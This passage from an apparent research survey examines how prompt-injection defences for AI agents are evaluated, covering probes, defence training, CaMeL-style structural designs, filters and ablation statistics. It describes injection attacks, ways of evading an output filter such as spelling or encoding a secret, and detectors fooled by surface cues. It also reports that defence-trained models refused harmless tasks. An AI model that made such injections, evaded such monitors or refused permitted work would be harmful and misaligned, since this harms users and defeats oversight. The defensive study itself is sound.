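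Disagreement between two tests is a warning sign only when they are supposed to measure the same thing. AgentDojo and InjecAgent would be a good pair to compare, but the audit had AgentDojo results for only five models. AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, a test of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, both measure compliance with harmful requests. Their results agreed, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, but the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97).

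The adjustment responds to a warning in *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) that apparent progress on safety benchmarks can be entangled with progress in general capability. In the audit, the strength of this link depended on the scoring rule. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.76 with R-Judge's F1 but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model judged safe.

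### The same questions in another format

The format of a question can also change a safety score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions from five sets, asking each question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Three sets test safety-related properties of chat answers: BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for repeating common misconceptions, and the sycophancy questions for telling users what they want to hear. The other two, MMLU and a set of facts about AI, served as controls because they have no safety content.

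| Benchmark | Questions | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

These figures are from the October 2026 revision. An earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave 83.0% for BBQ as multiple choice, which made the difference 16.2 points.

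A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the judge may simply have been more lenient than the program. According to the earlier account, a lenient judge would also have raised the two control scores, and neither rose. This is some evidence against general leniency, but the control on facts about AI has only ten questions, with a 95% interval from −16 to +15 points. The judge also had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on BBQ and strict on MMLU. The revised paper therefore attributes the differences to the whole measuring procedure, not to a change in the models' underlying safety.

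Question format can change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score on multiple-choice questions, 57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. On open questions, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

A scaffold can change a question's format without the testers noticing. Gringras tested six models with a scaffold that splits each question into parts and sends them to separate model calls. The combined safety score fell by 7.3 points, but most of those calls never received the multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored the options for a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options therefore probably caused much of the apparent drop in safety.

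### A detector that responded to the banner

Some developers train a probe, the simple classifier described earlier, on the model's internal activity to try to catch an injection before the agent acts. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested such a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that can read screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks and added a banner with a malicious instruction to the screenshot in one step of each task.

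The probe had an AUC of 0.998, meaning it had a 99.8% chance of giving a random attacked step a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. But the attacked screenshots had a banner and most of the clean ones didn't, so the probe could have achieved this score by detecting banners, without distinguishing malicious text from any other text.

Medical researchers deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo, a pill that looks like the drug but lacks the active ingredient. Li, Fan and Zhuang made three placebo banners and put each in the same place on the same screenshots. One had meaningless text with the same number of characters, one had a harmless instruction, and one was a coloured rectangle with no text. They used the same probe throughout, without retraining it.

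| Banner | AUC, this banner against clean steps | AUC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The scrambled banner set off the probe as reliably as the malicious one, so the probe seems to have responded mainly to the presence of text in a banner. An agent that relied on the probe could raise alarms over ordinary notices on harmless websites.

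The placebos don't prove that the probe ignores meaning entirely, as *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* states in its account of the same model, data and headline score. The probe may have picked up some of the meaning, because it scored the malicious banner above the harmless instruction on 18 of 20 test screenshots, although the study used only five harmless instructions. The scrambled text also kept the malicious text's punctuation and mix of capital letters, which the probe may have learned to recognise. With 20 malicious and 20 scrambled banners, the 95% interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference is still possible.

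Li, Fan and Zhuang used a different control for attacks hidden in a page's underlying text, where the probe's AUC was 0.705, and in a tool's output, where it was 0.771. They trained a second classifier on only four numbers: the position of the step, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. This metadata baseline had an AUC of 1.000 on both kinds of attack. The last number guaranteed this, because it is zero for every clean step and positive whenever somebody has inserted text.

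The baseline shows that a classifier could separate these test cases perfectly by length alone, so even a high AUC on them would be poor evidence that a detector recognizes attacks. It doesn't prove that the probe relied on length, and it would be useless as a detector in practice, where there is no clean version to compare with. A comparison with harmless insertions of roughly equal length is more informative about the probe, which scored the harmless text above the attack in 70% of the tasks for page text and 85% for tool output.

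Deleting a suspected cue is another way to find out what a probe responds to. *Probing is not enough* describes a probe that appeared to detect whether a model was in a monitored situation, with an AUC of 1.00. Deleting one tag, which identified the user as free-tier, reduced the AUC to 0.50. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length reduced it only to 0.88, so most of the drop came from losing that tag rather than from deleting text in general.

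*The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious intent fell from an AUC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed, so the probes now usually scored harmless prompts as more malicious than harmful ones. Deleting random words as a control would help show how much of that reversal came from the predictive words. David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* that even ordinary typos, about three per message, lowered one injection probe's detection rate by 12 points at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%.

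### Defences that learn the look of an attack

Training a model to resist injections can teach it similar shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested three training methods on small open-weight models, using AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data using special markers, while SecAlign and Meta SecAlign train it to prefer safe responses over ones that obey an injection. Li and Zhao recorded whether each agent produced a valid first action, before it had read any outside content, and whether it completed the task within ten steps.

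| Model | Defence training | Failed at the first step | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

The StruQ models mostly produced actions that the scaffold couldn't read, while the SecAlign models refused. In one case, a SecAlign model responded that it had no access to files, although its instructions listed the file tools. Mistral with SecAlign ran out of steps on 99% of the tasks. An agent like this would have a low attack success rate in an ordinary injection test because it would seldom get far enough to follow an injected instruction.

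Llama with StruQ failed at the first step in 77.3% of tasks but completed 80.4% of them, so it usually recovered when the scaffold prompted it to retry. The completion rates also look too high to compare with other AgentDojo results. Undefended Llama 3 8B completed 86.6% of tasks here, while the much stronger GPT-4o solved about 69% of the user tasks in the original benchmark.

Li and Zhao attribute all these failures to shortcut learning, in which a model learns surface features that happen to accompany attacks in its training data. That fits their tests on technical documentation. Llama with StruQ refused 43 of 61 harmless passages containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including an explanation of how to ignore spaces when comparing files. With SecAlign, it refused only one of 30 such passages on general topics but 14 of 31 about security. Shortcut learning fits the first-step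 failures less well, because they happened before the agent could have read an attack. Those failures could instead mean that the training damaged the model's ability to use tools.

Li and Zhao also report that defence training made Llama 3 8B worse at refusing attacks. The undefended model refused 82.7% of 289 attacks, compared with 37.4% after StruQ training and 26.7% after SecAlign training. But they had chosen 160 of those attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not, so the selection produced much of the drop. They describe the set as a way to find kinds of failure, not to estimate how often defences fail.

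Meta SecAlign shows that defence training doesn't have to ruin an agent's ability to use tools. It failed at the first step only slightly more often than the undefended models, and it refused almost no harmless prompts. But these results are little evidence that it is secure, since adaptive attacks still succeed against it almost every time.

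## Protections that hold by construction

SQL injection is a similar attack, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers solved the problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so the text could no longer act as a command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that better recognition of malicious text did not solve it. Nobody can separate commands from user text this way inside a language model, because its instructions and data are both ordinary language. Several recent defences therefore put the restriction outside the model, in code that controls what the agent can do.

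### Three tests for a structural protection

A developer who calls a protection structural should be able to show that:

- it has a mechanism that someone can name, with a reason why it stops the harm;
- it still works against new attacks, with a more capable agent and in different surroundings;
- the harm returns when testers remove it.

This is a working criterion and doesn't prove anything by itself. Nobody can try every attack, so the explanation of the mechanism has to cover the ones that testers haven't tried. The harm can also return only if the test includes an attack that would succeed without the protection.

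Output filtering is a borderline case. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in Gemini 2.5 Pro's system prompt and had an attacking model pose as a user to try to extract them. This isn't indirect injection, because the user is the attacker. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from each round. The output filter, code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in a reported 15,000 attacks, although the paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Every other defence used on its own eventually leaked all or nearly all of the secrets, the last after 277 rounds.

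The filter blocks any response that contains an exact match for the secret, however the prompt is worded. But an attacker could ask the model to spell the secret out letter by letter or encode it, and the filter would let the response through. The scorer also searched for exact matches, so it would have missed that leak too. The filter had already blocked almost every response the scorer could have counted. The score of zero therefore shows that the code ran correctly, but is little evidence about disguised leaks.

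Removing defences also produced mixed results. With no defence, the model revealed its whole prompt within ten rounds. When the researchers removed only the filter from the full set of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a secret. The worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30. The filter is a structural protection against word-for-word disclosure, but it does not stop disclosure in general.

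### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a more ambitious design. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes its parts. For the request to pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt, they would work like this:

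1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the file, extract the recipient and the amount, send the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the bill, a second, quarantined model reads the text and returns the recipient and the amount. It has no tools, and its answers go into the interpreter's variables, so it can't give the planning model instructions.
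4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. The account number carries a tag showing that it came from the file.
5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

If the bill contains an instruction to email the user's password to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends email. An attacker could instead get the quarantined model to return a different account number, and the plan would then run as written and pay the attacker. The Dual LLM pattern alone doesn't prevent this, which is why CaMeL adds the tags and policies. A policy could block payments to any account the user didn't supply, but it would also block payment of legitimate bills. CaMeL therefore asks the user to approve such actions, though Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who get many of these requests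 will stop reading them.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states the guarantee that the agent can run only the calls that the planner chose without seeing the environment, provided that the quarantined model controls no part of the sequence of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models the design mathematically and gives a noninterference theorem, under which changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that the system labels as trusted. In its example, an agent sends a message to an address it finds in an email. An injection in that email can't change the message's subject or body, but the address keeps its untrusted label, and a policy has to determine how the system handles the address.

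These guarantees hold however the attacker words the payload and however easily the quarantined model is misled, but they require correct labels and policies. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent misleading text, such as a false summary of a poisoned document. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels, including one in which an attacker triggers an error that reveals private information.

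### What the restrictions cost

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original evaluation, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found much larger losses when they ran CaMeL with five other models on the banking, Slack and travel tasks. The attack success rates (ASR) below are for AutoDojo's adaptive attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | ASR, no defence | ASR, CaMeL |
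|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL were in the travel suite. They may have tried only to change the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a particular hotel, and CaMeL isn't designed to stop that.

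The original evaluation used OpenAI's o3, a stronger planner than some of these models, which may explain part of the difference in tasks completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Other designs let the agent plan freely but check each action before allowing it. In AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the agent must request permission for every tool call. If the policy allows the call, the agent receives a signed token for that action only. In their banking example, the token covers a single payment and expires after 30 seconds, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source such as the user's request.

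On AgentDojo's 949 attacks, AgentCap lowered the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points. The drop might be larger in practice, because the researchers wrote the policies with AgentDojo's task descriptions in front of them, and a company can't list its users' requests in advance. They also didn't test adaptive attacks.

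Progent, the rule-based defence that Narisetty and colleagues tested with static and adaptive attacks, reduced task completion more. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the static attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. Workspace, one of the three suites in those averages, provided no evidence that Progent blocks attacks. The undefended agent read the payloads there and simply answered the user's question, so the attack success rate was zero with or without Progent.

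### How the choice of test affects the result

The tool filter has a mechanism that anyone can check, but its measured strength depends on how many of the benchmark's attacks need only the tools of the user's task. Suppose that the filter always keeps exactly the right tools, that the attacker's goal needs no others in a share $q$ of the cases, and that attacks work equally well in all cases. Then

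$$\text{ASR with filter} = q \times \text{ASR without filter}$$

In AgentDojo, 17% of attacks can use the same tools as the user's task. Multiplying that share by undefended GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) of 47.7% gives a predicted ASR of 8.1% with the filter, close to the measured 7.5%. If the share were half, the same filter on the same model would have an ASR of about 24%.

The filter's effect on task completion also varies. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo's published logs for 76 tasks. With the filter, GPT-4o had an ASR of 6.5% and completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 67.1% without it. *NOMOS* (2026) tested the filter on one suite, which must be banking, judging by the number of cases. The ASR was 11.8%, and task completion fell from 79.2% to 58.3% because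 the filter had removed tools that the user's task needed. A gate that checked each call against a written policy stopped every attack on that suite and lowered task completion by 8.3 percentage points.

The scoring rule also affects the results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) scores each attacked run twice, once with AgentDojo's checks and once with a rule that counts an attack as failed if the policy denied every tool call it could identify as serving the attacker's goal. The second rule is fairer to a defence that blocks calls, since at least one of AgentDojo's checks counts a call towards the attack's success even if it never went through.

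Benchmarks can also hide what strict rules cost. According to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore loses little there. They built 60 tasks that all require replanning, and put helpful instructions in the outside content, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the user to log in first. Ma and colleagues ran several defences on both benchmarks, with these results for GPT-4o-mini:

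| Defence | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn | Adaptive ASR, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

Progent seems to barely reduce the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, but it makes the agent nearly useless on AgentDyn. ROPE blocks a call only when a sensitive argument, such as a payment recipient, comes from untrusted content. It keeps most of the agent's usefulness on both benchmarks, so strict rules don't always make an agent much less useful, although Ma is also the lead author of ROPE. In tests by Li, Wen and colleagues, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDyn but completed no tasks. CaMeL needs policies written for each suite, and inadequate policies may partly explain why it completed none.

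Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 papers on defences and concluded that 34 of the defences can't handle tasks in which the agent's next action depends on what it has just read. They then tested several defences on such tasks. Progent almost always stopped attacks that switched the agent to a forbidden tool, but it did little against attacks that changed a tool call's arguments or faked the facts behind a decision, such as a weather report that determines what the agent does next. Progent's rules allowed the tool calls that these attacks produced.

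### Trained resistance and faulty policies

A model trained to ignore injected instructions has no mechanism that anyone can inspect in this way, and its training offers no guarantee. Its resistance can still be a real protection, since it comes from deliberate training and not from a fault in the test or the model's lack of skill. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of protection on the same trials. Its agents write programs in the language Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could leak data marked as classified. With this check, neither of the two models tested leaked a secret in 131 trials. Without it, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two. Sonnet leaked nothing in the 120 trials with injected instructions, even without the check, so the check made no difference to its result on those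 trials.

For some models, the safety CaMeL adds looks small compared with the loss in completed tasks. With CaMeL, successful adaptive attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from seven to two out of 389, while completed tasks fell from 40 to 23 out of 57. A company that expected only attackers of this strength might reasonably do without CaMeL. But the study's stronger attacks that turned text into pictures succeeded against Haiku in nearly all banking cases. The argument for CaMeL is that attackers can't add a step to the program by rewording the payload, however much effort they put in.

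That argument fails if the policy is wrong. With GPT-4o, about 48 attacks got past AgentCap. Some targeted only the text of the agent's answer, which a gate on tool calls can't control. In the rest, the policy left a dangerous argument unchecked or failed to mark a source as untrusted. The gate enforced its rules correctly in every case. Narisetty and colleagues describe a similar danger in FIDES, another system that labels data, where a value with a forgotten label counts as trusted.

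GPT-5.4 ran under the same policy, with the same gaps, and no attack succeeded. The policy would presumably have allowed the same harmful calls, so GPT-5.4 probably never made them. Part of its zero attack success rate is therefore due to the model and not to the gate. To find out how much, testers could run GPT-5.4 without AgentCap on the attacks that got through with GPT-4o.

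## Ablation as a test of what a protection contributes

Running GPT-5.4 without AgentCap would be an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures again. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term from physiology, where Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains in the nineteenth century to see which abilities they lost. The method assumes that the rest of the system keeps working. If an animal can't walk after the operation, the missing tissue may have controlled walking, or the surgeon may have damaged something else that walking depends on.

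Testers can ablate a defence, such as a filter, or a feature of the test environment, such as a step limit or a missing network connection. Most studies ablate only defences. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) surveyed 19 layered defences and found that, for 16 of them, contributions were measured by removing or isolating components. Ablating the environment is a more direct way to find incidental protections, because features such as a step limit are not listed as defences.

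### Removing a part or adding it

Let $r(S)$ be the attack success rate (ASR) when the set of protections $S$ is in place, and let $N$ be the full set. Testers can measure what protection $A$ contributes by removing it from the full system or by adding it to a system with no protection:

$$\text{Removal effect of } A = r(N \setminus \{A\}) - r(N)$$

$$\text{Addition effect of } A = r(\varnothing) - r(\{A\})$$

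*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) uses the addition design. It compares an undefended target with two copies, each with one family of defences added.

The two effects can differ greatly. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time with no protection, 5% with $A$ alone, 5% with $B$ alone and 4% with both. Removing either protection from the full system raises the ASR by 1 point, while adding either one to the bare system lowers it by 55. The protections are redundant, meaning that each stops most of the attacks the other would have stopped. Together they lower the ASR by 56 points, but the removal effects add up to 2 points and the addition effects to 110.

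The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages a protection's effect over every order in which testers could add the protections. With two protections, $A$ comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its share is (55 + 1) / 2 = 28 points. $B$ also gets 28, and the total is correct. For $n$ protections, the formula is

$$\phi_A = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{A\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[r(S) - r(S \cup \{A\})\bigr]$$

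It requires a measurement for every combination, which means eight for three protections and 1,024 for ten.

The right figure depends on the decision. A company that wants to drop $A$ and keep $B$ needs the removal effect, while a customer with no other protection needs the addition effect. The Shapley value of 28 points divides credit fairly, but it isn't the effect of either adding or removing $A$.

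### When the second protection belongs to the test

Now suppose $A$ is a filter and $B$ is a missing network connection in the test environment. Most attacks try to send files to an outside server, which is impossible without a network. The few that still succeed delete local files.

| | Network missing | Network connected |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 5% | 60% |
| With the filter | 4% | 5% |

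An evaluator who doesn't know about the missing connection sees only the first column. The evaluator ablates the filter properly, finds a difference of one point and concludes that the filter is hardly worth having. A company that drops the filter on this advice and connects its agent to the internet will have an ASR of 60%.

A filter that did nothing would give an attack success rate of 5% in the same environment, so the offline test can barely distinguish a filter that stops 11 in 12 attacks from one that stops none. To tell them apart, the evaluator also has to ablate the environment, for example by connecting the agent to a simulated outside server and rerunning both rows.

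Real test environments contain less obvious features that affect the ASR. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, changed details of Agent Security Bench (ASB) that should not affect safety, such as the order in which the agent sees its tools. Each agent had two legitimate tools and one from the attacker. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 193 of 400 cases (48.2%) with the tools in alphabetical order and in 118 (29.5%) with the order reversed. ASB capitalises the names of the attackers' tools, and the sorting program puts capitals first, so the attacker's tool came first in alphabetical order and last in reverse. For this model, listing the attacker's tool last protected the user about as much as a modest defence would. Reversing the order changed the ASR by at most 2.5 points for four of the seven models tested.

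The scaffold can contribute much more protection than that. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports that a model refused one malicious add-on in every run under Hermes Agent, while the same add-on succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs under two other scaffolds. The researchers chose this combination to study the effect of the labels that scaffolds attach to incoming content, because it showed the largest difference. A developer who tested a new defence against that add-on only in Hermes Agent would find no benefit, because the attack already failed in every run.

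### PACE and its eight combinations

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all eight combinations of three protections on the same 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. PACE checks each tool call just before it runs. Path confinement (P) looks for routes by which untrusted or secret data could influence a risky call, and usually blocks the call if it finds one. Capability and effect verification (C) checks whether the user's request authorised the call's effects. Boundary adaptation (B) adjusts how the system carries out its decisions, and mainly reduces needless refusals.

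| In place | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn ASR | AgentDyn tasks completed | ASB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| P | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| C | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| B | 33.3% | 76.8% | 23.3% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| P and C | 0.0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| P and B | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
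| C and B | 0.0% | 66.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, removing any one of the three from the full system leaves the ASR at zero, so a conventional ablation would show no contribution from any of them. Adding P or C alone lowers the ASR by 37.4 points, and adding B alone lowers it by 4.1. The Shapley values, calculated from the table, are about 18 points each for P and C and 1.4 for B.

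P and C do not deserve equal credit, though. With P alone, the agent completed 13.6% of its tasks on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn, so P stopped the attacks largely by preventing the agent from doing its tasks. B's main benefit is fewer refusals, and a developer who looked only at attack rates might have removed it as useless. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, C alone brought the ASR to zero but raised the refusal rate to 99.3%. Adding B lowered refusals to 1.6% and kept the ASR at zero.

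The last column shows a floor effect. On ASB, every combination has an ASR of zero, including the one with no protection, and the paper warns that "zero-ASR floors can prevent identifying a security benefit". The same problem arose with AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never worked even without a defence.

Chance can't explain why all 280 attacks on the undefended model failed in the ASB subset, because the same model had an ASR between 13% and 89% on the full benchmark, depending on the type of attack. The undefended agent also completed none of the user tasks in the subset, compared with about 30% on the full benchmark, so some fault in the setup may have kept it from doing anything, useful or harmful. Li, Wang and colleagues confirmed that the zeros for completed tasks came from the official scorer, but they do not explain them. If the agent wasn't working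 properly, that fault was an incidental protection in the ablation's baseline.

Only the full system had an ASR of zero on every benchmark. C and B together had a nonzero ASR only on WASP: 8.3% for one attack format and 16.7% for the other. WASP had only 24 cases, so if each format had 12, the evidence for keeping P is three attacks that succeeded without it. The researchers ran each case once and do not claim that any component's effect is statistically significant.

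### A search that deletes defences

Ablation can also be part of designing a defence. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically writes the protective part of a scaffold for a particular model and type of work. One component proposes written policies and enforcement code, the system tests them on attacks and ordinary tasks, and another component analyses the failures for the next round. The choice of final version depends on both the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of tasks completed, so a protection that blocks useful work without stopping additional attacks lowers the score.

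The search removed defences as well as adding them. Early versions often blocked attack routes one at a time, such as an upload command or a copy into a hidden folder. Later versions replaced these blocks with a general rule that data from a sensitive file may not leave the locations named in the task. This smaller set of defences also stopped routes that had not come up during the search. For the model Kimi-K2.5 in telecom customer service, the search deleted a generic safety policy that stopped no attack the more precise checks missed and lowered the task completion rate by 10 percentage points.

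This is a sensible use of the removal effect, since the other checks were staying. But removing a protection shows only whether it is redundant against the attacks tried. The deleted policy might have stopped an attack that none of the precise checks covers, and the search could not have detected that loss without trying such an attack. A developer could save deleted protections and retest them whenever somebody finds a new attack.

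An ablation of the search system itself shows that a useful component can look useless if it is tested only on the tasks used in the search. One component, the Criticizer, reads each proposed defence without seeing the test tasks and rejects rules that depend on accidental details, such as a particular filename. When the researchers removed it and repeated three searches, the resulting defences scored as well or better on the search tasks, but their combined score for safety and usefulness on new tasks fell by an average of 19.5 points.

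The paper's comparison with other defences also has a floor effect. GLM-5.2 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo with no defence, so EvoSafeHarness, CaMeL and two others all tied at zero. The only visible difference was in the share of tasks completed, which ranged from 33.1% with CaMeL to 79.3% with EvoSafeHarness. The model also completed 79.3% with no defence, so for this model and these attacks, using no defence did at least as well as any of the four on both measures.

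### What "switched off" means

An ablation must specify what happens to the work that the missing part used to do. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied this in BARBICAN, a security gateway from their own research group that inspects requests in stages. The last stage is a classifier that receives only borderline inputs, 7,453 of the 25,000 in their test. The gateway blocks most inputs that remain unresolved. They switched off the classifier in different ways and counted how many of the gateway's decisions changed:

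| What happens to borderline inputs | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| The gateway provisionally allows them, subject to later checks | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, so the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as malicious, its normal fallback | 12 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the effect of removing the classifier. The largest figure mostly measures the effect of the gateway's rule for unresolved inputs, which stopped applying once the gateway had provisionally allowed those inputs.

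The researchers also tried substitution, which keeps the classifier step in the system but fixes its answer. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, and always answering "benign" changed 140. Those 152 inputs were the only ones that any classifier in that position could affect, and all of them were attacks, so always answering "malicious" was the best possible choice. Installing a much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions.

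Substitution gives a clearer answer here because it changes only the classifier's verdicts, while deletion also changes how the gateway handles the inputs. But the two methods gave results of similar size in a simulated gateway built from public classifiers, where about half the borderline inputs were attacks and half were harmless, and the classifier clearly helped.

### Paired runs and the number of trials

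Testers should run both arms of an ablation (the versions with and without the defence) on the same cases. They can then use McNemar's test, which ignores cases with the same result in both arms and compares how many attacks succeeded only without the defence with how many succeeded only with it. Using the same cases prevents a difference in difficulty between the arms from looking like an effect of the defence.

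With unpaired trials, the number needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(v_1 + v_2)}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the size of the drop, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two attack rates, each multiplied by one minus itself. A rate of 10%, for example, gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Detecting a drop from 10% to 4%, as in the earlier example of a filter tested on 100 trials, takes about 280 trials per arm. Detecting the drop from 5% to 4% in the offline environment takes about 6,700. With the network connected, detecting the drop from 60% to 5% would take only about 15 (the formula gives eight, but it is unreliable for such small samples). An incidental protection therefore makes a real defence's effect look smaller, and more trials are needed to detect it.

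Pairing can reduce these numbers, depending on how many results change for other reasons. If the filter stops 1% of attacks and nothing else changes, about 780 pairs are enough to detect the drop from 5% to 4%. If 3% of cases change in the filter's favour and 2% change against it, the net effect is the same but the test needs about 3,900 pairs.

Results can change for reasons other than the protection being tested. In ASB, the order of the tools depends on the hash seed, a random number that Python picks when the program starts. Bounite and Iklassov found that a new seed changed 14.2% of the individual results for Llama 3.1 8B on average, although the overall ASR moved by at most 5 points because most changes cancelled out. ASB's "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, appeared to lower the ASR by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. They then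 ran the test with and without the defence under the same eight random tool orders. The ASR was lower with the defence under all eight, by an average of 4.8 points (p = 0.016).

They also simulated defences of known strength on the benchmark's 400 cases. With one run per arm, McNemar's test detected a 3-point drop only 29.5% of the time. With six runs per arm, each with the tools in a different random order, a test on the averages detected it every time. The extra runs helped because the tool order varied. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, repeating an identical request adds no information, and *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns against counting such replays as new samples.

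Interactions need even more trials. An interaction occurs when one protection's effect depends on whether another is present, and for two protections its size is

$$r(\varnothing) - r(\{A\}) - r(\{B\}) + r(\{A,B\})$$

In the opening example, the interaction is 54 points, which is the gap between the addition and removal effects. The estimate combines four measured rates instead of two, so detecting an interaction takes about twice as many trials per arm as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

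The effect of a defence can also depend on the model. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate simulated control rooms. Its full set of guardrails lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5.4-mini by 16.7 points in one configuration and 11.1 in another, but raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. One possible reason is that the guardrails react to structured outputs such as action requests, and Haiku put more of its harmful content in ordinary prose. An ablation on one model is therefore weak evidence of how much the same defence would help another.

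### What zero successes can rule out

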